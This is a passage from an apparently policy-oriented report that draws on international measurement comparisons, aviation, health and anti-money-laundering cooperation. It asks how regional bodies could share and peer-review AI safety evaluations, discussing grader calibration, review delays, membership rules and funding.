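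AI testers could try the same method. Suppose several Network members grade the same answers in English and reject 20% on average, while Singapore's team rejects 22%. In an ASEAN exercise with different answers, Singapore's team rejects 25% and a Cambodian team rejects 30%. The Cambodian team would then be about seven points stricter than the Network average, because the two-point and five-point gaps add up.

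That conclusion depends on Singapore being equally strict both times. A laboratory's error in measuring temperature may be stable for months, but the same graders can be strict about fraud and lenient about medical advice. In the Network's own tests, AI judges were too lenient in most languages and too strict in Mandarin. A regional AI comparison would therefore need a separate link for each subject, and perhaps for each language.

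#### What the comparisons have found

Comparisons can reveal mistakes made by even the best laboratories. In one comparison, 13 institutes measured the freezing point of zinc, about 420°C, and five differed from the reference value by more than the stated uncertainty (Bojkovski, 2026, *CCT WG-CMC Meeting*). If all the uncertainties had been right, normally at most one institute would have differed by that much. The Dutch institute was off by 2.5 thousandths of a degree, though its published uncertainty was 0.9 thousandths.

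The regions then ran more comparisons, looked for the causes, and concluded that the institutes' existing claims were still valid. That conclusion may well be right, but the reviewers were colleagues of the institutes whose claims were in doubt. A regional AI body would do better to have people from another region check results like these.

The 2016 review called the arrangement a great success but warned that it took too much work. The database had more than 24,000 claims then and has about 26,500 now, and reviewing them still depends on busy volunteers from the national institutes. Bojkovski reports that over the previous 12 months, the regions reviewed between 19% and 87% of the claims sent to them. Africa's organisation reviewed 68%, more than Europe's 62%, so a poorer region can do its share. But its figure for temperature measurement was only 23%, perhaps because few of its specialists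 work in that field.

Regions can openly decline to review a claim, but in about 30% of cases they lost their say because they didn't reply or didn't finish. Yamazawa (2025) warns in *JCRB Report* that some claims get through without review by any region, even after an automatic three-week extension. Treating silence as consent prevents delays, but it would be risky for a test of whether an AI model is safe.

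Other comparisons take much longer, and about 100 are unfinished after more than five years. One began in 2006, and the scientist responsible for its report wrote in March 2026 that it might never appear if he could not finish a draft before retiring in September. An AI comparison that took this long would describe models no longer in use.

Some delays are easy to fix. In early 2026, 145 claims were stuck because their authors had not answered requests for changes, and in many such cases the authors did not know about the requests. The number of stuck temperature claims fell from 32 to two in about three months. By 2022, a new database had already shortened reviews, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2022).

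#### How a new region joins

The measurement system has a clear procedure for admitting regional organisations, which the AI Network lacks. BIPM's *Coordination within the CIPM MRA* (2025) requires a new one to have published rules, technical committees and at least one competent national institute, or a plan and timetable for meeting these requirements. Once accepted, it can speak at meetings but not vote. After at least a year, it can become a full member if its structures are working.

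Each region has one vote, whatever its size, although decisions normally need consensus. A new region can comment on other regions' claims from the start, but can vote on them only in subjects where its own claims have passed review. Under similar rules, an African body could earn a vote on Kiswahili tests in the AI Network long before it had anyone who could assess hacking tests.

*Safer together* suggests an arrangement for AI like the one in measurement, in which the Network's members would recognise one another's safety evaluations. But it warns against relying too heavily on partners for critical work, because a political dispute could end the cooperation. Measurement scientists have their own task group on safe and trustworthy AI, according to OIML's *Examples of international activities*, though its first job is to produce an overview of AI regulation.

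### Which conditions went with success

Four systems are too few to prove what makes a regional body effective, but their records suggest that some conditions matter more than others.

| | Aviation | Health | Financial crime | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for countries to take part | Keeping their airlines in the air | Legal duty and early warnings | Avoiding the grey list | Worldwide acceptance of their certificates |
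| Who does most of the regional work | Shared inspectors and national staff | WHO and Africa CDC staff | Experts from member governments | Staff of national institutes |
| Outside check | ICAO audits | WHO requests for confirmation | Reviews by other members | Comparisons and reviews by other regions |
| Main weakness | Unpaid contributions and thin staffing | Slow approvals | Unequal influence on the standards | Slow reviews |

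Stable funding is most clearly linked to performance. Africa's aviation bodies lose staff and cancel work when members do not pay, and PASO improved during eight years of outside support. Uniting Aviation's *Collaborating for a safer future* reports that a forum of regional aviation bodies also called for sustainable funding. The measurement organisations depend less on a central budget because national institutes employ their experts. Most countries in Southeast Asia and Africa have no AI institute, so a regional AI body there would find this arrangement hard to copy and would need some paid staff of its own.

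A legal duty to report has a limited effect. Health has the strongest duty of the four fields, but there have still been serious delays in reporting. Measurement institutes have no duty to submit claims, yet they have published thousands because exporters benefit from certificates that are accepted abroad. People who report AI failures should also get something useful in return, such as a quick answer from the developer or a warning about similar cases elsewhere.

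Peer review is good at finding mistakes, as the zinc measurements show, but it needs enough qualified peers. A region with only one expert in medical AI has nobody to review that expert's work. It could invite a reviewer from another region, much as experienced measurement institutes mentor newer ones.

Emergency warnings should not have to wait for this kind of review. In aviation, when a dangerous fault appears in a type of aircraft, the authority in the country where it was designed sends safety instructions directly to the countries where the aircraft are registered. In health, WHO can also act on reports from outside government, which makes it harder for a ministry to hide an outbreak. Regional bodies can help with the response in both systems, but the first warning does not depend on them.

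### How AI differs

Several writers have tried to apply these models to AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) recommends learning from aviation's common standards and the health sector's rapid warnings. It also warns that AI governance cannot simply copy them, because AI systems act more autonomously, keep changing and affect many more fields at once.

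Rapid change in AI causes more problems for the measurement approach than for the others. The freezing point of zinc stays the same from year to year, but a developer may replace an AI model three months after it is tested.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an international body, borrowing from ICAO and FATF, that would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets agreed standards. Countries could refuse to export specialised AI hardware to those without a certificate. Such restrictions might influence governments that need foreign chips, but they would have less effect on the United States, where many leading developers are based.

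*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes combining common standards with help for countries that struggle to meet them. Regional bodies are better suited to providing this help than to setting the standards. They could prepare a small country for an assessment, as regional aviation bodies do before ICAO's audits, while a global body dealt with the developers.

The lack of agreed standards may be the hardest difference to overcome. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares making AI policy now to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, presents ICAO as proof that countries can replace differing rules with a common system. But ICAO's founders agreed on what an aircraft was in 1944, whereas UK AISI reports that the AI Network's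 members have yet to settle how to test a whole AI system.

The measurement arrangement partly avoids the first and last of these problems because it certifies laboratories, not the objects they measure. A regional AI body could likewise certify a team's ability to do a particular job. For example, a Kenyan team might claim that its grades for medical advice in Kiswahili match those of a panel of doctors at least 90% of the time. Reviewers from two other regions could check this on 200 answers with known faults. The team could then grade advice from each new model and be rechecked every year. Governments would not first have to agree on a single safety score.
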